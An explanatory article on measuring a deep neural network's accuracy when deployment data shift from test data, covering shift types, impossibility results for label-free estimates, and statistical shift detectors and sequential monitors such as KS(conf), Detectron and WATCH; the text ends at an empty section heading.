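# Measuring confidence in deep neural network tests when the data have shifted

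## What confidence in a test result means when the data change

Developers test a deep neural network by running it on examples whose correct answers they know and counting how often it is right. This measures its accuracy on data like the test data. In use, the network may receive different data, such as images of winter roads instead of summer ones, records of patients from a different hospital, or purchases by customers whose habits have changed. Researchers in software engineering, machine learning and statistics have proposed various measures of how far a test result still holds when the data change. These measure different things, and a tester who confuses them can badly misjudge a system.

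### The network, the test set and accuracy

A deep neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron uses weights learned in training to combine the numbers it receives into one output number. The last layer gives the prediction. In classification, the task that most of the testing literature deals with, the prediction is one class from a fixed list.

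*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey by Hu, Guo and colleagues of 90 papers on testing with few labels, describes the usual split of a dataset. Developers use training data to adjust the weights, validation data to check progress after each round of training, and test data, which they keep out of training, to report the final performance. For a classifier, that performance is usually the accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly.

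The held-out test set comes from the same collection as the training data, so both follow the same distribution. This means that each kind of input, and each label for it, has the same probability in the two sets. Data from this distribution are called source data. The inputs that the network receives in use are called deployment data, or operational data in some papers, and they usually arrive without labels. Deployment accuracy, which most tests should establish, is the share of these inputs that the network gets right. Accuracy on source data is a sound estimate of deployment accuracy as long as the source and deployment distributions match. Any difference between them is called a distribution shift.

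Some shifts in the data reduce a network's accuracy much more than others, and some do not reduce it at all. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 98.68% of the ordinary test set correctly. Accuracy fell to 92.07% when half of the test images came from a corrupted version of the collection, and to 50.06% when half were adversarial, meaning that an algorithm had altered them to cause mistakes. Since the other half were still ordinary digits, the network must have misclassified nearly all of the adversarial ones. When the researchers instead changed the mix of digits so that about a third were zeros, accuracy was 98.97%, slightly higher than on the original set.

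### Three ways in which data shift

In this section, x is an input and y is its correct label, p denotes probabilities in the source data, and q denotes probabilities in the deployment data. For example, p(y | x) is the probability that input x has label y in the source data, and p(x | y) is the probability of input x among source examples with label y.

Under *covariate shift* the inputs change in frequency, but the correct label for a given input keeps the same probabilities:

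q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x).

A road camera films more dark scenes in December than in June. A stop sign in the dark is still a stop sign.

Under *label shift* the classes change in frequency, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution:

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y).

Statisticians also use the names target shift and prior probability shift for label shift (*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, 2022). *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives an example involving causes of death. The proportion of deaths from each cause may differ between hospital and home, but patients who died of the same cause are likely to have had similar symptoms in both places.

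Under *concept shift* the relation between input and correct label itself changes:

q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x).

Suppose a bank's network predicts from an application form whether a borrower will repay. In a recession, a borrower with the same income and debts is more likely to default. The network still gives the same answer, so it is wrong more often.

The same shift can fit more than one of these definitions. By Bayes' rule, a change in class frequencies also changes q(y | x) wherever the classes overlap. For example, if an illness becomes rarer, a patient with a cough is less likely to have it. The formula for concept shift, taken literally, therefore includes most label shift. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes in q(y | x) that new class frequencies do not explain. A real deployment can also combine several types of shift.

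### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

A test report could list a mean confidence of 97%, a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 93%, and coverage of 71%. All three can be correct at once because they describe different things.

The 97% is an average of model confidence, the score that a network attaches to its own prediction. A classifier's last layer typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns the raw outputs into positive numbers adding up to one, and model confidence is usually the largest of these numbers. It can be read as the probability that a prediction is correct only if the network is calibrated, meaning that model confidence matches the actual share of correct predictions. For example, about 90% of all predictions with a score of 0.9 should be correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues,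 2022) cites earlier findings that networks calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated on a new domain, so the score is least dependable on shifted data, where a tester would most like to use it.

The range from 88% to 93% is an estimate of deployment accuracy. To compute it, a tester labels a random sample of deployment inputs, counts the correct predictions and uses a method whose ranges contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. A one-sided version, such as "at least 88%", is called a confidence bound. Confidence here describes the tester's method, not the network's scores. The guarantee depends on how the tester drew the sample. An interval computed from source data estimates source accuracy, however narrow it is.

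The 71% is a coverage score: the share of a defined set of internal network behaviours that the test set triggers. A simple version counts the neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. The score describes the test set in relation to the network, much as code coverage in ordinary software testing describes which statements a test has run. It needs no labels, so it doesn't depend on whether a single prediction was right, and a test set with a score of 100% is compatible with any deployment accuracy whatever. Someone who wants to infer accuracy from it needs separate evidence that the two go together. (Statisticians use "coverage" in yet another sense, for the share of cases in which an interval or a set contains the true answer.)

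### What "objective" can mean

The abstract of *DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024) uses the phrase "objective confidence measurement" about testing deep neural networks under distribution shift. The paper's method scores a test set by its coverage of the neurons that carry over to new data.

"Objective" can reasonably be read to mean that a fixed procedure computes the confidence number from recorded data, so that another tester gets the same number. This is demanding in practice, because the second tester needs the same network weights, the same inputs with the same preprocessing, and every setting the procedure leaves open, such as thresholds, the choice of layers and the seed of any random step. If the first tester picked a threshold by eye and did not write it down, the result isn't objective even in this modest sense.

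An objective number can still depend on assumptions. Anyone with the network and the test set can reproduce LeNet-5's 98.68% accuracy on ordinary digits, but as an estimate of accuracy on the half-adversarial set, that figure is wrong by more than 48 percentage points. The error comes from assuming that the two datasets resemble each other, and repeating the calculation does not expose it.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle deployment accuracy

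Suppose a network has made predictions for 1,000 unlabelled deployment inputs, and consider two possible sets of correct labels, A and B. The network is 95% accurate if its predictions are scored against A, which matches 950 of them, and 60% accurate if they are scored against B, which matches 600.

A label-free method works from the labelled source data, the network and the unlabelled deployment inputs. It may use neuron outputs, model confidence, distances between datasets or a second network trained for the purpose. These are all the same whether A or B is true, so the method must return the same answer in both cases. If it returns 95%, it is exact under A and 35 points too high under B. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 77.5%, which is 17.5 points off in either case. An interval that holds in both cases must include everything from 60% to 95%. Adding randomness to the method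 doesn't help, because its answers would follow the same distribution under A and B. More inputs don't help either, because they give a more detailed picture of q(x) but no information about which labelling is true. The values 95% and 60% are only examples, and without any assumption about the labels, every accuracy from 0% to 100% fits the same data.

If the deployment photographs look just like the source photographs, it is often reasonable to doubt labelling B, under which the network gets 40% of them wrong. That doubt relies on the belief that photographs which look alike have the same labels. This is a belief about q(y | x), and it comes from knowing something about photographs, not from the unlabelled inputs.

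Garg and colleagues prove this argument as a theorem. Even someone who knows the full source distribution p(x, y) and the full distribution of deployment inputs q(x) can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these, together with the assumptions made, leave a single possible q(y | x). The proof supposes that two versions of q(y | x) remain and constructs a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a label that the first version makes less likely than the second does. The classifier's error is then higher under the first version, but the data are consistent with both. The theorem concerns methods that must work for any classifier. For one particular network, two versions of q(y | x) may happen to give the same accuracy, so its tester could make a weaker assumption but would still need one.

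A more recent result concerns prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that a system returns instead of a single label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers sets that must contain the correct label at a stated rate, such as 90%, within every class. It constructs two deployment distributions with identical inputs. A certain class occurs in one region of the input space under both distributions, and in a second region under only one of them. A label-free rule produces the same sets in both cases, so to be reliable in both it must also list the class in the second region, even though the class doesn't occur there under one of the distributions. The rule can therefore be valid, but only by returning larger sets than necessary. Similarly, an accuracy estimate is always valid if its interval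 runs from 0% to 100%, but such an interval gives no information about the accuracy.

Han and colleagues limit their result to unrestricted shift, so it doesn't imply that label-free methods fail on every real shift. In their experiments, they set thresholds on source recordings of human actions, aiming for prediction sets that contained the correct action 90% of the time for each class. When only the camera view changed, the sets contained the correct action 93% of the time on average. When the recordings came from a different dataset, the figure was 49%, and for the weakest class it was practically zero. Nobody could have predicted from the source thresholds alone which of these would happen.

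The older impossibility theorems come from domain adaptation, the study of how to learn a classifier for one distribution from labelled data of another. Estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier is a separate problem, but both problems lack labels from the deployment distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the two distributions of inputs are similar, that some classifier in the class under study does well on both, and covariate shift. Without deployment labels, no learner is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the theorems in full. For certain distributions, every such learner faces some labelling under which, with probability at least one half, its error is at least one half.

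The survey also gives an example in which a classifier is perfect on the source data and the measured shift is tiny, yet the classifier fails on almost all the deployment data. The inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, spaced 0.01 apart. The source inputs are the odd multiples of 0.01 and all have label 0, while the deployment inputs are the even multiples and all have label 1. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both sets. Among classifiers that cut the line at a single point, the best on the source data makes no mistakes there but is wrong on at least 99% of the deployment data. The standard distance measure for this kind of classifier puts the two sets of inputs only 0.01 apart.

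Unlabelled data become useful once an assumption connects the inputs to the labels. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the input domain grows, even under very strong assumptions, but that most of it can be unlabelled deployment data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a two-dimensional example with no such connecting assumption, in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data can determine which of the two axes a classifier should rely on.

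### Which assumptions restore an answer

Under covariate shift, a guarantee is possible again if every input that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in the source data. The example with odd and even points violates this condition. When it holds, the tester can weight each source result by q(x)/p(x), the input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the source data, and average the results. Under label shift, a guarantee is possible with the weights q(y)/p(y). The deployment class frequencies are unknown, but the tester can work them out from the unlabelled inputs if the classes are distinct enough. For the method that Garg and colleagues describe, this means that no class's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others'. Han and colleagues add a weaker kind of assumption, which limits the ratio between the deployment and source distributions. This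 can support a guarantee without specifying the deployment distribution exactly.

These assumptions lead to different answers from the same data. In an invented example, the input is a test strip that is either positive or negative, and the network predicts "ill" for a positive strip and "healthy" for a negative one. In the source data, half of the people are ill. The strip is positive for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so 45% of strips are positive and the network is right 85% of the time. In deployment, only 24% of strips are positive.

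If the shift is a label shift, the strips are still positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so the drop in positive strips to 24% means that fewer people are ill. The share of ill people s satisfies 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24, which gives s = 0.2, and deployment accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 88%. If it is a covariate shift, the probability of illness given each strip result is unchanged. In the source data, 40 of every 45 people with a positive strip were ill and 45 of every 55 with a negative strip were healthy, so deployment accuracy is 0.24 × 40/45 + 0.76 × 45/55, or about 83.5%. Accuracy in the source data was 85%, so it rises under label shift and falls under covariate shift. Under concept shift, the relationship between strip results and illness can change, so deployment accuracy could take any value.

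Garg and colleagues use two classes with bell-shaped distributions to make the same point, that no single method can be right under both the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions. Their claim that the formulas for the two assumptions disagree for every classifier is slightly too strong. The proof has a sign error, and the formulas agree when the source classes are equally frequent and the cut-off is midway between them. The conclusion still holds because it requires the formulas to disagree for only one classifier.

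How much this matters in practice can be seen in a case from Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel (the model is a set of decision trees, but the problem is the same for a network). Recorded user activity drops. Users may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a fault in the data pipeline may have filled in zeros for users who are as active as ever, in which case a recorded zero no longer means what it used to and q(y | x) has changed.

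Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared two label-free estimates of the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy for the cancelling class that runs from 0 to 1. Reweighting, which assumes covariate shift, was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. Optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and keeps the old label, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the pipeline had failed. When both causes were present, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.06. The choice of assumption mattered more here than any refinement of the calculation. Testers can rarely make that choice from unlabelled data, because the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from them, according to *Importance Weighting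 for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026).

### The tester's choices, in order

The tester should first write down the quantity to be measured, the population and the tolerated error. For example, a test can establish, to within two percentage points, the share of frames from the fleet's front cameras this winter that this version of the network gets right, but it can't establish that the network is accurate in general. If some classes matter more than others, the tester should measure accuracy within each class, because a good average can hide a class on which the system nearly always fails.

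The next step is to check for shift by comparing the deployment inputs with the source inputs. A clear difference is a reason to stop relying on the source result. Finding no difference is some evidence that the source result still applies, but it doesn't prove it, because concept shift can occur without changing the inputs.

If labels are obtainable, the tester should label a random sample of deployment inputs. Even a very small sample can distinguish between the two labellings above, which a million unlabelled inputs cannot do. If the network is 95% accurate, the probability that it gets at least 16 of 20 random inputs right is above 99%. If it is 60% accurate, that probability is about 5%. A precise estimate of accuracy takes many more labels.

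Sometimes labels come too late or cost too much. A bank, for example, may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. The tester then has to use a label-free estimate, and should state next to it the assumption it relies on and the reason to believe that assumption in this deployment. A tester at a clinic might write, "88%, if the share of ill people is the only thing that has changed, which we expect because the clinic now screens people without symptoms." Stating the assumption lets a reader who knows the clinic dispute it.

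## Testing whether the deployment data have shifted

A tester who has a good result on source data and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs can check whether the source and deployment inputs plausibly come from the same distribution, usually with a two-sample test. The test can show that the inputs have changed, with a known rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure deployment accuracy.

### How a two-sample test works

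The null hypothesis is that source and deployment inputs follow the same distribution. The tester computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the two samples become less alike. Samples from the same distribution still differ by chance, so the tester sets a threshold that the statistic seldom exceeds when nothing has shifted. The false-alarm rate is how often it does so, for example in 5% of such cases. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real shift, which depends on the kind of shift and the number of inputs. Small samples reduce power, so a statistic below the threshold is then weak evidence that the data have not shifted.

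The threshold can be derived from theory for some statistics. For others, the tester can pool the two samples, split the pool at random into two groups many times, and record the statistic each time. The threshold is the value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% of the splits.

The tester must also decide what to compare. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a few hundred photographs provide little information about a distribution in that many dimensions. Most tests therefore compare something smaller, such as the outputs of a late layer, the softmax outputs or model confidence. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that earlier work detected several artificial image shifts from about 200 inputs by testing each softmax output separately. With ten classes, the tester can run each of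 the ten tests at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the overall rate within 5%.

Reducing the inputs to a few numbers, such as confidence scores, can hide a shift. Different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores, and no test on those scores can then tell the input distributions apart, however many inputs the tester collects.

### KS(conf), step by step

*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) applies the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares distributions of single numbers, to batches of a model's confidence scores. Because it uses only these scores, the method also works on a commercial network whose maker does not disclose its internals.

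Before release, the tester runs the network on n source inputs and sorts their confidence scores. The tester assigns the value k/(n + 1) to the k-th smallest score and interpolates linearly between neighbouring scores. The resulting curve F gives the approximate fraction of source scores at or below any given score. For example, if F(0.9) = 0.3, about 30% of source inputs have a confidence of 0.9 or less.

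In use, the tester collects a batch of m deployment inputs, converts their scores with F, and sorts the resulting ranks r₁ to rₘ. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test statistic is the largest gap between the share of the batch at or below a given rank and that rank itself:

KS = the largest value, over k = 1, …, m, of k/m − rₖ and rₖ − (k − 1)/m.

Suppose a batch of five inputs has the ranks 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. Four of the five, or 80%, are at or below 0.30, compared with 30% of source inputs. This gap of 0.50 is the largest in the batch, but it is below the 5% threshold of 0.563 for five inputs, so the test raises no alarm. For a batch of 1,000, the threshold is 0.043, and a gap of 0.05 would trigger an alarm. When n is much larger than m, the threshold for a false-alarm rate α is roughly √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). The threshold is the same for every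 network, including overconfident ones.

Sun and Lampert tested five image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used 50,000 other ImageNet photographs as the reference. With batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test detected 100% of batches made up of animals from new classes, video frames, or a single repeated image. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when average confidence is too low, missed every batch of bobcats, seals, sheep or blue whales. The networks had not been trained on bobcats but were more confident about them than about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

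The same experiments show why batches are necessary. If a test uses one score at a time, its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the mixed animal images it was below 0.2 on every network, so a single-image test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect at most about one such image in five.

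How well the method detects camera faults depends heavily on the network. At one level of sensor noise, it needed a batch of 300 images for reliable detection with the small network SqueezeNet, and 10,000 with the much larger NASNetAlarge. A worse fault can also be harder to detect. With NASNetAlarge, the method needed 30 images when 60% of pixels were turned black or white, but 1,000 when 80% were, because the network's confidence had risen again. NASNetAlarge labelled images of pure black and white noise "window screen", with higher average confidence than it had on ordinary photographs. The method did not detect a left-to-right flip of the images with any of the five networks, even in batches of 10,000.

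The thresholds assume that the inputs in a batch are independent. Consecutive video frames closely resemble each other, so the standard threshold can produce far too many false alarms on them. An attacker who can alter every image without changing the distribution of confidence scores can evade the test.

### What the sample size does to the verdict

KS(conf) treats the stored curve F as exact. If the source sample is no larger than the deployment batch, chance affects both, and the tester needs the two-sample threshold, which is approximately

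√(ln(2/α)/2) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

At the 5% level the first factor is 1.358, so two samples of 1,000 inputs each differ significantly if their cumulative curves are at least about 0.061 apart at some point. The threshold is about 0.19 for samples of 100 and about 0.006 for samples of 100,000.

In one hypothetical case, a network's confidence is never below 0.5 on source data, but a faulty camera supplies 15% of the deployment images, and the network gets all of these wrong with confidence below 0.5. With samples of 100, the true gap of 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.19, so the test usually misses a fault that could lower accuracy by almost 15 points. If the camera supplies only 1% of the images and the samples contain 100,000, the gap of 0.01 will almost certainly trigger an alarm, even though accuracy has fallen by at most one point.

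A "significant" result in a shift report means little without the sample sizes and the size of the gap. The tester should decide in advance what gap would matter and then collect enough inputs to detect it. With two samples of about 1,500 inputs each, the significance threshold is about 0.05, so detecting a gap of that size reliably takes larger samples.

### Other ways to compare two samples

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole vectors, such as the outputs of a late layer, instead of single scores. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is large when a and b are similar. If x and x′ are independent source inputs and z and z′ are independent deployment inputs, then

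MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where E is the average over random draws. The value is zero if the distributions match, and with a suitable kernel it is positive whenever they differ. When inputs resemble others from their own sample more than those from the other sample, the value grows. Random splits of the pooled data provide the threshold. The difficulty is to choose a kernel that responds to relevant differences, and some versions train a neural network for this purpose.

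The tester can also compare the data by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The tester labels each input "source" or "deployment", trains the classifier on part of the data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions match and both groups are the same size, the classifier can do no better than guess. On 200 held-out inputs, guessing gets 113 or more right only about 4% of the time, so that result is evidence of a shift at the 5% level. This method lets the tester inspect the inputs that the classifier most easily identifies as new, but it needs enough deployment data to both train and test the classifier.

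SafeML, a monitoring approach that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the features of recent inputs with those of training examples, class by class. Because the recent inputs have no labels, it groups them by the class the network predicts. It can use several distances between the cumulative distribution curves of the recent and training features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the curves, and the Kuiper distance is the sum of the largest gaps in each direction. The Cramér–von Mises distance sums squared gaps along the whole curve, and the Anderson–Darling distance also does this but gives more weight to the extremes. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

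The choice of distance can change the conclusion. Suppose every source input scores 0.99, and so do all but 5% of the deployment inputs. If that 5% score 0.97, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.05 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. If they score 0.10, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is still 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.0445. SafeML uses the distance to decide whether the system should carry on, gather more data or hand over to a person. A distance has a false-alarm rate only once someone sets a threshold, for example by computing the distance for many batches of fresh source data. Estimating the loss of accuracy from a distance also requires an assumption about the labels.

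### When a shift matters

A change in the inputs can be harmless. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of a network that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital begins to admit more young adults, the ages shift, but accuracy may even improve because the training data contain plenty of young adults and their risk is easy to predict. If instead a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the ages can stay the same while the predictions for children become wrong. A test on the inputs cannot detect this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

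The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will fall. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed database join may empty a group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one other column may substantially reduce its performance. They also cite studies of engineering practice in which measures of data drift correlated only weakly with losses of performance.

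For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changes in the patient data and changes in the model's performance. The performance tests need deployment labels, which in medicine are often late, expensive or missing. Several researchers have therefore looked for a test that needs no labels and responds mainly to harmful shifts.

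### Detectron: can a second network disagree?

Ginsberg and colleagues developed such a test, called Detectron. It trains additional classifiers to disagree with the deployed network on the new inputs as often as possible while still performing well on source data. This is difficult if the new inputs resemble the source data, because what a classifier has learned from the source data also largely determines its answers on the new inputs. Disagreement becomes easy when the source data do not determine how the new inputs should be classified.

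During training, each source example contributes the ordinary classification loss. With N classes, each deployment input x contributes

−(1/(N − 1)) × the sum of log g_c(x) over all classes c except f(x),

where f(x) is the deployed network's prediction and g_c(x) is the probability that the new classifier gives to class c. This term is smallest when the new classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes. With m deployment inputs, the term has the weight 1/(m + 1). Ginsberg and colleagues justify this by counting rewards. With 50 inputs, contradicting the network on all of them earns 50/51, which is less than the reward for getting one more source example right.

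Each later classifier trains only on the inputs where no earlier one has disagreed with the network, and the procedure stops after at most five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of deployment inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with the network. To find the threshold, the tester runs the whole procedure on 100 unseen source samples of the same size and takes the disagreement rate that 5% of them exceed. This can require training 500 classifiers, but the tester can do it before release, and each one starts from the deployed model and needs little further training. A variant of the test averages the probabilities from all the classifiers and compares their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, on source and deployment inputs.

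The experiments used three shifts that lower accuracy. The first was a new collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The second used tissue slides from different hospitals, and the third used heart-disease records from different countries' health systems. The table gives the percentage of 100 random deployment samples that each test flagged as shifted, for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ensemble in the last row is a group of ordinary networks not trained to disagree.

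| Test | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy variant | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on softmax outputs | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Classifier for source against deployment | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
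| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |

Detectron's advantage is clearest with very few inputs. On the tissue slides it detected 97% of samples of ten, where the next best test in the table detected 42%. On the new CIFAR-10 images, several of the other tests did no better than a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by itself. (On the heart-disease records, Detectron used decision trees rather than a neural network.)

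These experiments measure how often Detectron detects harmful shifts and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has shifted. They do not measure how often it raises an alarm over a harmless shift, which a tester would most like to know about a test for harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) raises this objection against disagreement-based monitoring in general, and adds that existing methods still need the training data after the model is deployed. Its own method, D3M, raised few false alarms under harmless shifts and comes with a proof that it detects harmful ones. The proof depends on assumptions about how the distribution changes, as any guarantee made without labels must.

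### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to one test. If a tester runs an independent test every day for 30 days and the data don't shift, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the expected number of false alarms is 1.5. Sun and Lampert note that operators who receive many false alarms tend to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

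When the number of tests is fixed, a simple correction is to divide the significance level by that number. Running each of the 30 tests at 0.05/30, or about 0.17%, keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Each test then has less power to detect a shift, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold for two samples of 1,000 rises from 0.061 to about 0.084.

Most monitors have no fixed end date. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely on a stable model will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on streams of evaluation scores for language models. A rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares a recent average with a reference value, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A classical change detector with thresholds tuned on drift-free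 data had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% in the same two datasets, but it detected one subtle real change in 8% and 40% of the streams.

### Methods that allow checking at any time

Sequential methods keep the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the tester checks the data. One such method, useful when labels arrive, is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals for accuracy, updated with each new label, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a probability of, say, 95%. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a confidence sequence stays valid if the tester stops collecting data for any reason, even because the latest interval looks good.

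A simple construction spends an error allowance of α/(t(t + 1)) on the interval after t labels. These allowances add up to α over an unlimited period. If the labelled inputs are an independent random sample and accuracy is constant, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the interval a half-width of

√(ln(2t(t + 1)/α)/(2t)).

A tester who checks accuracy after every new label needs confidence intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. After 1,000 labels with α = 5%, a simple interval of this kind, built from Hoeffding's inequality, extends 9.4 percentage points either side of the measured accuracy, compared with 4.3 for a single interval from the same inequality. More refined constructions are narrower. The tester raises an alarm when the whole interval lies below the required accuracy. This simple version reacts slowly if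 accuracy drops suddenly after a long good period, because the average still includes all the old results.

Conformal test martingales instead accumulate evidence of change from the p-values of successive examples. For each new example, the tester computes a score for how strange it is, such as the difference between the predicted and actual values. The example's p-value is the share of scores so far, including its own, that are higher than its own, with a random rule for ties. A very strange example has a p-value near 0. If the examples come from an unchanging distribution, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

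The tester then bets imaginary money against that pattern, starting with 1. Prinster and colleagues multiply the money after each p-value by a factor

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, and the tester must choose it before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of ever reaching c times the starting money is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. If ε stayed at −1 and every p-value were 0.05, the money would pass 100 after 13 examples.

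### WATCH: separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm over any sufficiently clear change, even a harmless one. To avoid this, WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs. When it passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more frequent each input has become. The main martingale, which tracks inputs and labels together, uses these estimates as weights to test whether the estimated covariate shift explains the new data.

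If only the input martingale signals a change, WATCH classifies it as a mild covariate shift to which the method has adapted. If both martingales signal a change, WATCH classifies it as a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. If only the main martingale signals a change, WATCH classifies it as concept shift. This diagnosis is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but an input martingale that signals no change may lack the power to detect one. Inaccurate weight estimates can also cause the main martingale to signal a change.

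In an experiment on medical-expenditure data, the inputs shifted harmlessly after the 500th of 3,000 examples. On average, the standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. On small photographs, WATCH adapted to a mild brightness change that affected fewer than half of the images, and it raised an alarm when a severe change affected 70%. Prinster and colleagues also measured how many examples WATCH needed to detect concept shift on three datasets, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. It needed about 116, 190 and 173 examples on average, compared with about 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the error rate directly.

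A tester can detect some changes sooner by accepting a weaker guarantee. One version of WATCH limits how often false alarms occur on average, instead of the probability that one ever occurs. Prinster and colleagues required an average of at least 20,000 examples between false alarms, and the detection delays fell to about 102, 156 and 143 examples. For a system that handles 1,000 inputs a day, that setting allows a false alarm roughly every 20 days.

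WATCH needs the correct label for each example, so any labelling delay adds to these figures. The first four versions of the paper also omitted a necessary condition from the general theorem on independent p-values. Once the values of the earlier examples are known, a new example must not depend on their order. The fifth version adds this condition and shows, with a counterexample of three observations, that the theorem fails without it. Prinster and colleagues state that the covariate-shift test satisfies the condition, so the experimental results still hold.

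If a monitor keeps adding new examples to its reference set, examples from after a change gradually make the new distribution look normal. Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by keeping the set fixed. But ranking every new example against the same set makes the ranks dependent, so the standard argument for the false-alarm limit fails. Kuang and Xia restore the limit by deriving the exact distribution of each rank given the previous ones. They also prove that the size of the reference set limits the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the distribution, however much deployment data is collected. Since WATCH also fixes its reference set once it starts to adapt, its 1/c limit may hold only approximately from then on.

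Other recent monitors target a particular kind of failure. Farran's PITMonitor tracks the calibration of a model's predicted probabilities, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's error has risen too far above its level under normal conditions. The second test's null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred, so a harmless change in the inputs is not evidence against it. This makes it more useful than a test for any change at all when the tester is concerned with accuracy.

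### DNN-OS: ordering labels when predicted accuracy falls

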